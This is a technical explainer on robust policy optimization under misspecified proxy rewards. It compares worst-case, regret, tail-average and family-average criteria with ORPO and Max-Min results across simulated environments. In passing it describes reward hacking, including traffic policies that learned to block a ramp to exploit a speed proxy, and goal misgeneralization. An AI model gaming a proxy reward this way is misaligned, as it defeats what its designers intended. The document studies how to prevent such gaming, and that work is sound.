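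The right-hand side is 0.31 at $r = 0.3$, 0.75 at $r = 0.6$ and 2.06 at $r = 0.9$. So with a weak proxy, a policy has to move almost entirely in the proxy's direction to have any guarantee. Policy B's ratio is 1.41, so it would meet the condition only if $r$ were above about 0.82.

The designer can always get a score of 0 by keeping the reference policy. They can also mix a risky policy with the reference policy. If a coin toss before each run decides whether to use policy B or the reference policy, both $p$ and $s$ halve, so the worst-case return rises from −0.53 to about −0.27. Mixing in this way improves the worst case of any policy with a negative score.

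Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize worst-case return with a method they call *Max-Min*. The policies' estimated worst-case returns are −268 in the traffic simulator, −63 in the pandemic simulator, −1.71 in the glucose simulator, −1.37 in tomato watering and −0.10 in chatbot training. These are mostly far better than ORPO's scores, such as about −19,600 in traffic, but all five are below the 0 that the reference policy would get. On these estimates, none of the five policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, although all five did have a higher true return. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, training started from a copy of the reference policy, so it should not have ended below 0 if it had really maximized the formula for worst-case return. The negative scores probably come from some combination of imperfect optimization and errors in the estimated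 occupancy ratio.

### How the penalty differs from ORPO's

ORPO, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, also subtracts a penalty from the proxy return. Dividing the worst-case formula by $r$ doesn't change how policies rank, and it makes the two easy to compare. With a normalized proxy, the objectives are

$$\text{ORPO: } \; p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Max-Min: } \; p - \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\, s$$

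ORPO's penalty grows with the whole departure from the reference policy, while Max-Min's grows only with the sideways part, because every candidate reward assigns the same value to the rest. But Max-Min's multiplier is larger. At $r = 0.3$, it is about 3.2, compared with about 0.95 for ORPO.

Policy A shows the effect of the first difference. It moves only in the proxy's direction, but ORPO subtracts 0.8 from its proxy return of 1. The lower bound on true return that Laidlaw and colleagues derived guarantees A an improvement of 0.33, whereas the exact worst-case improvement for this family is 0.60.

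Liu and colleagues call ORPO's worst-case guarantee weak, which is true of its size, but at the same $r$, ORPO's objective and the worst-case return formula certify exactly the same policies as improvements on the reference. For a policy with a positive $p$, ORPO's objective is above zero when $p^2 > (1-r^2)(p^2 + s^2)$. This simplifies to $r p > \sqrt{1-r^2}\,s$, which is the condition for a positive worst-case return.

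They can still rank those policies differently. In the four-pair example, suppose policy C spends 60% of its time in the first pair and 40% in the second, while policy D spends 42.5% in each of the first two pairs and 7.5% in each of the others.

| Policy | $p$ | $s$ | ORPO objective | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 1.41 | −0.39 | −0.53 |
| C | 1 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
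| D | 0.7 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

ORPO's objective ranks C above D, and C has the higher proxy return. D has the higher worst-case return because it gives up some proxy return to avoid a bet between pairs 1 and 2. If the family contains the true reward, D has the better guarantee. ORPO's objective does not reflect this because it is based on a looser bound.

### Pairs that the reference policy never visits

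The formula covers only policies that spend no time in unseen pairs. None of the three conditions constrains the reward in an unseen pair, so a candidate reward can be arbitrarily low there and still belong to the family. A policy that spends any share of its time in such pairs therefore has no lowest return.

The same problem develops gradually as the reference policy visits a pair less often. Suppose it spends one millionth of its time in some pair. At $r = 0.6$, the residual has a variance of 0.64, and a reward of roughly −800 in that one pair accounts for all of it. A policy that spends 1% of its time there could lose about 8 standard deviations of return. If the reference policy visited the pair a hundred times less often, the possible loss would be about 80 standard deviations, and it grows without limit as the share approaches zero.

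This result is reasonable given the assumption. If nobody has any information about a type of behaviour, a correlation measured elsewhere can't show that it is safe. But the result makes the score useless for comparing policies, because a policy that visits one new pair once scores minus infinity, the same as a policy that visits only new pairs.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a lowest possible reward, $R_{\min}$, and giving it to every unseen pair. The worst-case return is then the formula's value over the pairs that the reference policy visits, plus $R_{\min}$ times the share of time spent in unseen pairs. In tomato watering, the Max-Min policy has a worst-case return of −1.37 over the visited pairs and spends about 0.001% of its time in unseen ones. ORPO*, a version of ORPO that trains the network for the occupancy ratio more thoroughly, has a worst-case return of −1.09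 over the visited pairs and spends about 0.003% of its time in unseen ones. Max-Min has the better total only if $R_{\min}$ is below about −13,500 standard deviations, which is hard to imagine for a reward that counts watered plants. In the continuous environments, Liu and colleagues leave unseen pairs out of the score and report the share of time spent there separately.

### Training against the worst case

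Maximizing a minimum often requires two learners, one that improves the policy and another that searches for the reward that hurts it most. The formula removes the need for the second learner. Max-Min training begins by running the reference policy to estimate the proxy's mean and standard deviation, and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
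2. Normalize the proxy reward for those pairs and average it to estimate $p$.
3. Estimate the occupancy ratio $L$ for each pair, usually with a second network, and from it the chi-squared divergence.
4. Estimate $p^2$ from two independent batches of runs by multiplying their averages. Squaring a single average would give a result that is too high on average, because the square of random error is never negative.
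5. Update the policy to increase the worst-case return, using proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

In the last step, the reward for each pair is, up to a constant and a scale,

$$\tilde Z - \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r\,s}\left(L - p\,\tilde Z\right)$$

This is the worst-case reward for the current policy, so each update trains the policy on the candidate under which it currently does worst. If the current policy were B, that reward would be −0.53 in pair 1 and 1.73 in pair 2, and the update would shift some time from pair 1 to pair 2. The updates need to be small because if the policy moved entirely to pair 2, its worst-case reward would become the mirror image of this one and it would score −0.53 again. A gradual shift brings it close to policy A.

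Liu and colleagues prove that the method approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, though it may not be the best policy. The remaining error shrinks with more iterations and larger batches, and more slowly with more samples for the occupancy ratio. The proof assumes that the reference policy visits every pair with at least some minimum frequency, so it does not cover the unseen pairs that cause the most trouble. The shortcut also depends on the simple shape of the family. If the candidates were neural networks, for example, there would probably be no formula, and training would again require two learners.

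### Robust decision processes with uncertain rewards

Max-Min training belongs to an older body of work on *robust Markov decision processes*, which seeks the policy with the highest worst-case return when some part of the environment or the reward is known only to lie in a set. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that most work on imprecisely specified problems used this criterion, but that researchers had concentrated on algorithms for uncertain transitions (uncertainty about which state follows an action). It also describes a method by McMahan, Gordon and Blum that finds the best worst-case return by linear programming.

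Uncertain rewards are in one respect easier to handle than uncertain transition rules, because changing the reward doesn't change where a given policy spends its time. For a fixed list of candidate rewards, each return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the problem is to choose the occupancy measure that maximizes the smallest return. Linear programming solves this exactly in small environments.

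Much of the theory relies on an assumption called *rectangularity*. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, describe the version in which the uncertain transitions for each state-action pair can vary independently of every other pair's. An efficient step-by-step calculation then finds the best policy, which can be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. When the rewards are independently uncertain, the problem reduces to giving each pair its lowest possible reward and solving an ordinary decision process.

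Independence makes the worst case much more pessimistic, though. In the four-pair example, the lowest reward that any candidate gives to pair 1 is −0.53, as it is for pair 2. A rectangular set would allow both at once, which would lower policy A's worst-case return from 0.60 to −0.53. No r-correlated candidate gives both pairs −0.53, because a lower reward in pair 1 requires a higher one in pair 2 to preserve the mean and the correlation. Liu and colleagues cite this coupling as one reason their family is less conservative than a rectangular one.

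The coupling also explains why the best policy may have to act at random. In an ordinary decision process with a known reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Suppose the four pairs are four actions available in a single state, so that a deterministic policy must choose the same action every time. Its worst-case return is −0.53 for either of the first two actions and −1.73 for either of the others, so every deterministic policy does worse than the reference policy. Policy A, which chooses between the first two actions with equal probability, has a guaranteed return of 0.60.

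The benefit comes from hedging, since any candidate reward that makes action 1 bad must make action 2 good, and a policy that takes both can't lose on both. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives a similar example with uncertain transitions, where choosing between two actions at random guarantees an improvement of 1/2 over the existing policy, while no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement. A deterministic policy can still hedge if the two state-action pairs belong to different states that it passes through in turn, because it can spend time in both.

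The best policy doesn't need memory either when only the reward is uncertain. A policy's return under every candidate reward depends only on its occupancy measure, and a memoryless policy can reproduce any occupancy measure by choosing each action with the right probability in each state. When transitions are uncertain, whether memory is needed depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) states that memoryless randomized policies are enough if the uncertainty is independent from state to state and forms a convex set within each state.

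However, Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a randomized policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to justify to practitioners in a field such as healthcare. If a hospital used policy A to choose between two treatments, two patients in the same condition could receive different ones. The guarantee of 0.60 would apply to the average over patients, and under the reward in the table above, half of them would get the treatment worth −0.53.

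## Scoring by family averages, tail averages and regret

A worst-case return depends on a single candidate reward, which may be as absurd as the one that values blocked ramps in the road example. A traffic planner who uses worst-case scoring can reduce such a candidate's influence only by removing it from the family, whereas an average can give it a small weight. Regret instead compares each return with the best that any policy could achieve under the same reward.

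### Weighing rewards by probability

If a designer has beliefs about the true reward, the natural score is the family-average return, which weights the return under each candidate reward by that candidate's probability. This is easy to compute for the road family, which has only two members.

| Policy | Return if blocked ramps are bad | Return if they are good | Average, even weights | Average, 99% sure they are bad |
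|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep traffic in free flow | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Block the ramp | −4.03 | 6.92 | 1.45 | −3.92 |

With even weights, blocking the ramp ranks first. If the planner is 99% sure that blocked ramps are bad, the order reverses, and the average for free flow is close to its true return. The order changes at about 58%, so the planner's estimate doesn't have to be precise.

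Averaging also makes training simple. Because return is linear in the reward, a policy's average return over a family equals its return under the average reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use this fact in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for chatbots whose users want different things. The average depends only on the users' mean reward for each answer, however much they disagree. A designer can therefore compute one average reward and train on it with any standard algorithm. Some deterministic policy will be optimal, so the designer can avoid the random choice between treatments that worst-case training may require.

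Over many projects, a designer with accurate probabilities can expect the most true return by choosing the policy with the highest average each time. Worst-case scoring gives up some of that return to protect against rewards that rarely turn out to be the true one.

This argument assumes that returns under different rewards are in comparable units. If one candidate reward measures delay in seconds and another in minutes, the first has 60 times as much influence on the average. Liu and colleagues give every candidate a standard deviation of 1 for their worst-case scores, but this choice of units is only a convention. The designer might care far more about a typical variation under one candidate than under another.

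### Why an even average ranks policies as the proxy does

A designer without such beliefs may want to treat all candidates alike. Each candidate in the r-correlated family is the sum of $r\tilde Z$, which all of them share, and a residual $E$ of fixed length. If every direction of the residual is equally likely, then $E$ and $-E$ are equally likely and the residuals cancel. The average reward is $r\tilde Z$, so

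$$\text{family-average return} = r p$$

where $p$ is the policy's normalized proxy return. Since $r$ is positive, this score ranks policies exactly as the proxy does. Training on it is the same as training on the proxy without any penalty, which is how the cars learned to block the ramp.

The returns still vary around this average. Under a given candidate, the return differs from $rp$ by $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,s$ times the cosine of the angle between the residual and the policy's sideways movement, whose length is $s$. If the residual can point in $d$ independent directions, the average squared cosine is $1/d$, because the squares of $d$ coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. The standard deviation of the returns is therefore

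$$\text{spread} = \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}\; s}{\sqrt d}$$

and the worst-case return lies $\sqrt d$ spreads below the average. Here $d$ is the number of pairs that the reference policy visits, minus two, because the conditions on the mean and the correlation each remove one direction.

In the four-pair example, $d = 2$ and $r = 0.6$, and the four policies have these scores:

| Policy | Family average | Spread | Share of rewards under which it beats the reference | Worst-case return |
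|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 100% | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 68% | −0.53 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.16 | 100% | 0.37 |
| D | 0.42 | 0 | 100% | 0.42 |

Policy B's return is $0.6 + 1.13\cos\theta$, where the angle $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between 0° and 180°. The return is positive for angles below about 122°, which gives the 68%. Someone who wants the best odds of a large gain could reasonably choose B over D, since B beats the reference policy under two-thirds of the family and can reach 1.73. But the average doesn't distinguish B from A, which has the same average and no risk.

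Grand-Clément proves a theorem that relates the two scores. If a set of rewards is convex and compact, and we find the best achievable return under each reward in it, the lowest of those returns equals the highest worst-case return of any policy. We can make a family convex by adding every weighted average of its members, which leaves each policy's worst-case return unchanged. Maximizing the worst case is therefore like preparing for the least favorable probabilities over the rewards in the family. In the four-pair example, equal weights are the least favorable. They give an average reward of 0.6 times the proxy, under which no policy can get more than 0.60, and policy A guarantees 0.60.

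The result for B depends heavily on the number of directions. Suppose the reference policy visited 202 pairs instead of four, so that $d = 200$. A policy with the same $p$ and $s$ as B would still have a worst-case return of −0.53, but its spread would be only 0.08. Its average of 0.60 would be 7.5 spreads above zero, so it would beat the reference policy under almost every candidate.

Treating all directions alike is therefore a strong assumption in a large environment, because it amounts to being nearly certain that the proxy's errors in different pairs cancel out. But a designer's errors are often systematic. For example, a designer who forgets about cars waiting on ramps will misjudge every state with a queue in the same direction.

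### Sampled rewards in three test environments

The symmetry argument fails when a family contains some residuals but not their opposites. Suppose the proxy measures speed, a second feature measures smoothness, and the two are normalized and uncorrelated under the reference policy. At $r = 0.6$, the only candidates among weighted sums of these features are 0.6 × speed + 0.8 × smoothness and 0.6 × speed − 0.8 × smoothness. A designer who knows that smooth driving is never bad can exclude the second. Under the remaining candidate, a policy with a return of 1 on speed and −0.5 on smoothness scores 0.2, while one with returns of 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.72, although the proxy ranks the first policy higher.

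Liu and colleagues use a family of this kind, in which every reward is a weighted sum of known features and no weight is negative. One of their training methods, Linear Max-Min, maximizes the worst-case return over this family. They also used such families to test all their trained policies in the traffic and pandemic simulators. For each correlation level, they sampled 1,000 sets of weights that satisfied the correlation condition, drawing each weight uniformly between 0 and 1, and computed the mean and variance of each policy's return. The features were those of the true reward, so they included commute time and political cost, which the proxies lacked.

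Tomato watering has no natural list of features, so they added random noise to the proxy reward of each pair that the reference policy had visited in 1,000 runs. They kept 20 resulting rewards that met the correlation condition.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Max-Min over a wide range of $r$; Linear Max-Min near 0.3 | Max-Min over a wide range of $r$; Linear Max-Min near 0.7 to 0.9 | Max-Min at every level |
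| ORPO* compared with ORPO | Higher average near 0.7 and 0.9 | Higher average at nearly every level | Lower average at every level |
| Reference policy | Lowest average, fairly small variance | Lowest average, highest variance | Lowest average, lowest variance |

The Max-Min policy is trained for the worst case but also has the highest average return. In traffic, this is partly because it has the highest normalized proxy return, 3.63 compared with 3.41 for ORPO, so even an average that simply followed the proxy would rank it first.

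The pandemic result can't have the same explanation, because ORPO has a higher proxy return there than Max-Min or ORPO* (1.75 compared with 1.25 and 1.18), yet both beat it on the sampled average at most correlation levels. The likely reason is that the ORPO policy incurs political cost, which nearly every sampled reward penalizes to some degree, while the Max-Min and ORPO* policies incur none. The average reflects this flaw and the proxy return doesn't, because the family includes political cost and the proxy omits it.

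As $r$ falls, the methods' averages move closer together and the variances grow, which fits the formulas above.

The averages also depend on how Liu and colleagues drew the weights. In the pandemic simulator, the true reward gives the level of restrictions a hundredth of the weight it gives infections. If two weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first is a hundredth of the second or less in only about one draw in 200, before any check on correlation. Most of the sampled rewards therefore give restrictions much more weight relative to infections than the true reward does. The researchers also left these rewards in their original scale, so rewards with large numerical values count for more in the mean.

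The tomato result is harder to interpret because Max-Min had the highest sampled average, although ORPO has the highest proxy return in that environment (6.83 compared with 4.68 for Max-Min). Noise with a mean of zero should cancel over enough draws, so that the average ranks policies by proxy return over the visited pairs, but twenty draws may be too few. If anything, the unseen pairs should have helped ORPO, because the test kept the original proxy reward for them and ORPO spends more time in them than the other policies do.

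Liu and colleagues also suggest training on the average return over many sampled rewards, though they expect this to take a lot of computation and the sampling to be difficult in large environments. A more basic problem is that return is linear in the reward, so training on the average return is the same as training on the average of the sampled rewards. If the samples are spread evenly around the proxy, their average gets closer to a multiple of the proxy as more are drawn, and the policy will learn to exploit the same flaws. Averaging helps only if the samples contain information that the proxy lacks.

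One of their chatbot comparisons fits this reasoning. They trained five small reward models from the same starting network and preference data, with different random seeds, and used the mean of the five scores as the training reward. The resulting chatbot scored 16.12 under the large reward model that stands in for the true reward, compared with 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.32 for Max-Min and 16.51 for ORPO. The five models probably share many errors, which averaging can't remove.

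### Where the probabilities could come from

The proxy gives some evidence about what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method called inverse reward design in 2017. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method infers the intended objective from the proxy and the environment the designer wrote it for. The environment matters because designers tend to mention only what makes a difference there.

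Bayes' rule shows how this could work in the road example. Suppose a planner starts out 90% sure that blocked ramps are bad. If the designer wrote the proxy for a road without ramps, leaving ramps out tells the planner nothing and the probability stays at 90%. If the road had ramps, a designer who minded blocked ramps would probably have mentioned them. Say such a designer forgets to do so one time in five, while a designer who likes blocked ramps always leaves the speed proxy as it is. The probability that blocked ramps are bad then falls to

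$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.64$$

This is just above the 58% at which the ranking by average return changes. If the planner assumes that designers forget one time in ten, the probability falls to 47% and blocking the ramp scores best on average. The inference can therefore lead from a sensible starting belief to a terrible policy if the planner overestimates how careful the designer is.

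For some questions, a designer has no basis for choosing any probability, a situation known as *Knightian uncertainty*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that averages over possibilities that have meaningful probabilities, takes the worst case over the rest, and allows any combination of the two. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in simple single-state problems with uncertain environments, but the same calculation works for uncertain rewards.

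For example, suppose a designer is 80% confident that the proxy is exactly right and otherwise knows only that the correlation is 0.6. Policy A scores $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.92$, and policy B scores $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-0.53) = 0.69$. The designer's confidence in the proxy raises both scores, but the possible loss under B still lowers its score.

### Averaging over the worst rewards

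A *tail average* is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of rewards, measured by probability. In finance it goes by the name of conditional value at risk. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the family average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst-case return over the rewards that have some probability. A standard formula for it is

$$\text{tail average} = \max_t \left\{ t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\max(0,\; t - J(\pi, R))\big] \right\}$$

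The best $t$ is the return that the policy falls below with probability $\alpha$, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it.

This score suits a designer who takes bad outcomes seriously but doesn't want one far-fetched candidate reward to determine the score. Suppose again that the planner is 99% sure that blocked ramps are bad. For the free-flow policy, the worst tenth of the probability consists of 1% at a return of 0.01 and 9% at a return of 0.93, so the tail average is above 0.8. The far-fetched candidate lowers this score a little, whereas it brought the worst-case return down to 0.01. Blocking the ramp scores −4.03, because the worst tenth lies entirely within the candidate that penalizes it.

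A tail average is also a worst case over beliefs. It equals the policy's lowest average return when an opponent can change the probabilities but can't raise any of them to more than $1/\alpha$ times its original value. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the opponent can raise a reward's probability from 1% to at most 10%. This makes $\alpha$ easier to choose, because it reflects how wrong the designer believes the original probabilities might be.

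For a list of sampled rewards, finding the policy with the best tail average is about as easy as finding the one with the best worst case. Both problems are linear programs over occupancy measures, and the tail average needs only one extra variable per reward, for the shortfall.

If all directions are equally likely in the four-pair example, policy B's returns on its worst tenth of rewards range from −0.53 to −0.48 and average about −0.51. This average is hardly better than the worst case because, with only two directions, a large share of the candidate rewards lie close to the worst one.

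In the version with 200 directions, the corresponding policy has a tail average of about 0.46, because a sum of many small independent errors is rarely far from its mean. Its worst-case return is −0.53 in both versions. The tail average therefore has the same weakness as the even average. In a large environment, a policy can score well mainly because the designer assumed that errors cancel.

The choice of $\alpha$ can also decide a close comparison. Policy D has a return of 0.42 under every reward, while C's return varies and averages 0.60. Over the worst tenth of the family, C averages 0.38, so D scores higher. C scores higher once the tail covers more than about 36% of the family. There is no general reason to prefer 10% to 40%, but a designer can report both.

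Small samples also make tail averages hard to estimate. With 20 sampled rewards, as in the tomato test, the worst tenth contains two. The traffic and pandemic samples have 100 rewards in the worst tenth, enough for a useful estimate, but Liu and colleagues report means and variances instead of tail averages. Variance is a poor substitute because it penalizes a policy for unexpectedly good returns as much as for bad ones.

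### Regret and the best achievable return

Worst-case return has another weakness, which doesn't involve probabilities. Suppose there are two possible rewards, with best achievable returns of 1 and 6.

| | First reward | Second reward | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 1 | 6 | | |
| Policy X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Policy Y | 0.9 | 5 | 0.9 | 1 |

Policy X's worst-case return is 0.1 higher than Y's. X earns that extra 0.1 under the first reward, but it earns 4 less than Y under the second. X's regret is 0 under the first reward and 5 under the second, while Y's is 0.1 and 1. Under the *minimax regret* criterion, which decision theorists usually credit to the statistician Leonard Savage, the best policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret, in this case Y.

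Most people would probably also choose Y, and regret justifies that choice without requiring probabilities. No policy can earn much under the first reward, so a low return under it is weak evidence of a policy's quality. Worst-case scoring still focuses on such rewards because they produce the lowest returns.

Regret also doesn't depend on where each reward's zero is. If we subtract 10 from every value of the second reward, the returns under it become −9 for X and −5 for Y. Y now has the higher worst-case return, although the policies haven't changed. The regrets stay the same because the best return also falls by 10. The r-correlated family avoids this problem with worst-case return by setting the reference policy's return to zero under every candidate, which makes sense when people would otherwise use the reference policy.

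When the designer has probabilities, average regret ranks policies the same way as average return. It equals the average of the best returns minus the policy's average return, and the average of the best returns is the same for every policy. With even weights, X has an average regret of 2.5 and an average return of 1, while Y has an average regret of 0.55 and an average return of 2.95, so Y ranks first on both measures.

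For the r-correlated family, we can derive the largest regret in the same way as the worst-case return. Compare a policy $\pi$ with some alternative $\beta$, and let $G_\pi$ and $G_\beta$ be their sideways movements. The candidate that most favors $\beta$ over $\pi$ has its residual pointing along $G_\beta - G_\pi$, which gives

$$\text{largest regret} = \max_\beta \left\{ r\,(p_\beta - p_\pi) + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\lVert G_\beta - G_\pi \rVert \right\}$$

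If the four pairs are four actions in a single state, each policy's largest regret can be found by comparing it only with the policies that always take the same action. The largest regrets are 1.13 for A, 1.31 for D, 1.36 for C, 1.73 for the reference policy and 2.26 for B. Worst-case return gives the same order, so in this example choosing between regret and worst-case return matters much less than choosing between either of them and the average.

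Regret also has a drawback, since the policy whose largest regret is smallest can do worse than the reference policy under some candidate reward. For instance, if Y earned −0.5 instead of 0.9 under the first reward, its largest regret would be 1.5, still far below X's. If the reference policy has a return of zero, Y might then make things worse, and a traffic authority that mainly wants to avoid harm would have good reason to choose X.

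Finding a new policy can also change the ranking. Suppose a third policy earns 7 under the first reward and −10 under the second. Its own largest regret is 16, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best return under the first reward to 7, which makes X's largest regret 6 and Y's 6.1. X now ranks ahead of Y, although neither policy's returns have changed.

Regret is hard to measure for trained policies because researchers can only estimate the best achievable return by training a policy to reach it. In tomato watering, ORPO did better than the policy trained on the true reward. Treating the latter's return as the best achievable therefore gives ORPO a regret of −0.63, although a correctly measured regret cannot be negative.

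### Training a chatbot to minimize regret

Computing the largest regret is also harder in general. For a finite list of rewards, a designer can solve for the best return under each one and then use a linear program much like the one for worst-case return. For an infinite family, the designer has to search over rewards and rival policies together. Wang and colleagues note that minimax regret problems are intractable (NP-hard) even in some settings with a single decision.

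They find a tractable case in chatbot training, where the policy chooses one complete answer to each prompt. For a given prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the proxy reward of answer $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the chatbot gives it. The true rewards may differ from the proxy rewards by a total of at most $\delta$ over all answers. The largest regret is then

$$\delta + \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i$$

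The middle term is largest for an answer that has a high proxy reward but that the chatbot seldom gives. One way to produce the largest regret is to add the whole error $\delta$ to that answer's proxy reward, so that its true reward is much higher than its proxy reward.

An invented example shows how this differs from worst-case training. Three answers have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta$ is 0.5. The worst-case return is the expected proxy reward minus $\delta$ times the probability of the policy's most likely answer, because the most damaging error lowers that answer's reward.

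| Objective | Probabilities of the three answers | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy return | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Highest worst-case return | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Worst-case training gives the first two answers equal probability, even though the first has a higher proxy reward. Minimizing regret gives both some probability, but most of it goes to the first. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-minimizing policy always gives each answer other than the top one a probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and gives the top answer the rest. As $\delta$ grows, the threshold falls and more answers receive some probability. The policy approaches always choosing the top answer when $\delta$ is close to zero, and choosing evenly among all answers when $\delta$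 is very large.

No one can list every possible answer to a prompt, so the training algorithm works with a small group of sampled answers. It replaces the maximum in the formula with a smooth approximation and adds a bonus to the proxy reward of answers that score well but have low probability within the group. $\delta$ grows with the KL divergence from the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model is less reliable for unfamiliar answers. This takes the place of a penalty in the objective for moving away from that policy.

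In the paper's benchmark, this method reached a peak score of 1.43 under a held-out "gold" reward. Two standard methods that train on the proxy, GRPO and proximal policy optimization, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and worst-case training reached only 0.79. This is good evidence that worst-case training can be too cautious, at least for this family of rewards. The result doesn't carry over directly to Max-Min, whose family of rewards limits the correlation under a reference policy, not the total error for each prompt. Peak scores also overstate how well every method would do in practice, because a designer without the gold reward wouldn't know when to stop training.

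The limit on total error is open to the objection that Laidlaw and colleagues raised against earlier robust methods, which assumed a maximum difference between proxy and true reward. If one answer could be disastrous in a way the proxy misses entirely, $\delta$ would have to be large enough to cover it, and the recommended policy would spread its probability over very many poor answers.

### Regret as a guide to questions and training environments

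A large regret also means that more information about the reward would be valuable. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier therefore ask the designer questions that seem likely to reduce the largest regret. In the example with policies X and Y, the useful question is which of the two rewards is true. If the designer answers "the second", switching from X to the best policy for that reward gains up to 5 units of return.

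An example from Grand-Clément shows how much such information can help. One of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the policy has no initial information about which is which. Without feedback, the best guaranteed return is 0.5, achieved by choosing at random each time. If the policy can observe its first reward, it can choose the better action from then on, which raises its return to 0.95 with a discount factor of 0.9. All the scores in this section treat the designer's uncertainty as permanent, so they undervalue policies that would learn more after deployment.

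Researchers have also applied regret to differences between training environments. In *goal misgeneralization*, a policy learns in environments where the intended goal and some other goal call for the same behaviour, and then pursues the wrong one where they differ. Suppose the goals differ in 1% of training environments. A policy with the right goal earns 1 in every environment, while a policy with the wrong goal earns 0 in that 1% and 1 in the rest. The second policy's average return is 0.99, so training on the average does little to correct it. Its largest regret is 1, so training to minimize the largest regret has to improve its behaviour in the rare environments. Liu and colleagues cite *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Sadek and colleagues, as a precedent for using the same criterion when the designer doesn't know $r$.

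## Whether a better worst case goes with a better true return

If the true reward belongs to the family, a policy's worst-case return is a lower limit on its true return. Raising that limit doesn't necessarily raise the true return, and a policy with a high limit can have a lower true return than one whose limit is too low to be useful. Experiments are needed to show how often the two measures go together in trained policies, and the fullest comparison is by Liu and colleagues.

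### True and worst-case returns in five environments

Liu and colleagues trained policies in the traffic, pandemic, glucose, tomato and chatbot environments, with five random seeds for each method. Every method received only the proxy reward. They ran Linear Max-Min only in the traffic and pandemic simulators, because the other proxies don't break down into a useful list of features. They left ORPO* out of the chatbot test.

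The researchers chose Max-Min's $r$ by worst-case return and ORPO's penalty strength by true return, so each method had an advantage on the measure used to choose its setting.

The returns below are normalized, so the reference policy has 0 on both measures. The worst-case figures leave out unseen pairs.

| Environment | Measure | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
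| Traffic | True | 16.91 | 10.26 | 12.70 | 16.46 |
| | Worst case | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | True | −1.04 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 3.65 |
| | Worst case | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | True | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | not run |
| | Worst case | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | not run |
| Tomato watering | True | 6.28 | 4.00 | 4.56 | not run |
| | Worst case | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | not run |
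| Chatbot | True | 8.30 | not run | 5.38 | not run |
| | Worst case | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 | not run |

Max-Min has a better worst-case return than ORPO in all five environments, but a better true return only in the pandemic and glucose simulators. In the traffic environment, ORPO has the highest true return of the four methods and the lowest worst-case return.

The chatbot test also included a policy trained on the mean score of five reward models. Wizwand's *Policy Optimization on RLHF*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists its true return as 2.31 and its worst-case return as −1.70. The true return agrees with the unnormalized scores Liu and colleagues report, but the worst-case return has no similar check.

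With that policy included, pairing the trained policies within each environment gives 21 pairs. By a count from these figures, the two measures agree on which policy is better in 11 pairs and disagree in 10, about what chance would give. Two of the agreements are close to ties, because Max-Min and ORPO* have nearly equal true returns in the pandemic and glucose simulators. The measures agree on all three pairs in the glucose simulator and five of the six in the pandemic simulator, but on none of the three in tomato watering.

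### Why the two measures disagree in traffic

At $r = 0.3$ in traffic, the proxy term $rp$ contributes about 1.0 to ORPO's worst-case return of −19,600 and 1.1 to Max-Min's −268. The rest comes from the penalty for sideways movement, so ranking these policies by worst-case return is almost the same as ranking them by how far they moved sideways.

A large sideways movement widens the range of possible returns equally in both directions. By the formula, ORPO's return could be anywhere from about −19,600 to about 19,600, depending on which candidate reward is true. Its return under the experimenters' chosen reward is 16.91, very close to the middle of that range. Max-Min's range is far narrower, from −268 to about 270, and its true return is also near the middle. The width of the range is of little use in predicting where the return under a particular reward will fall within it.

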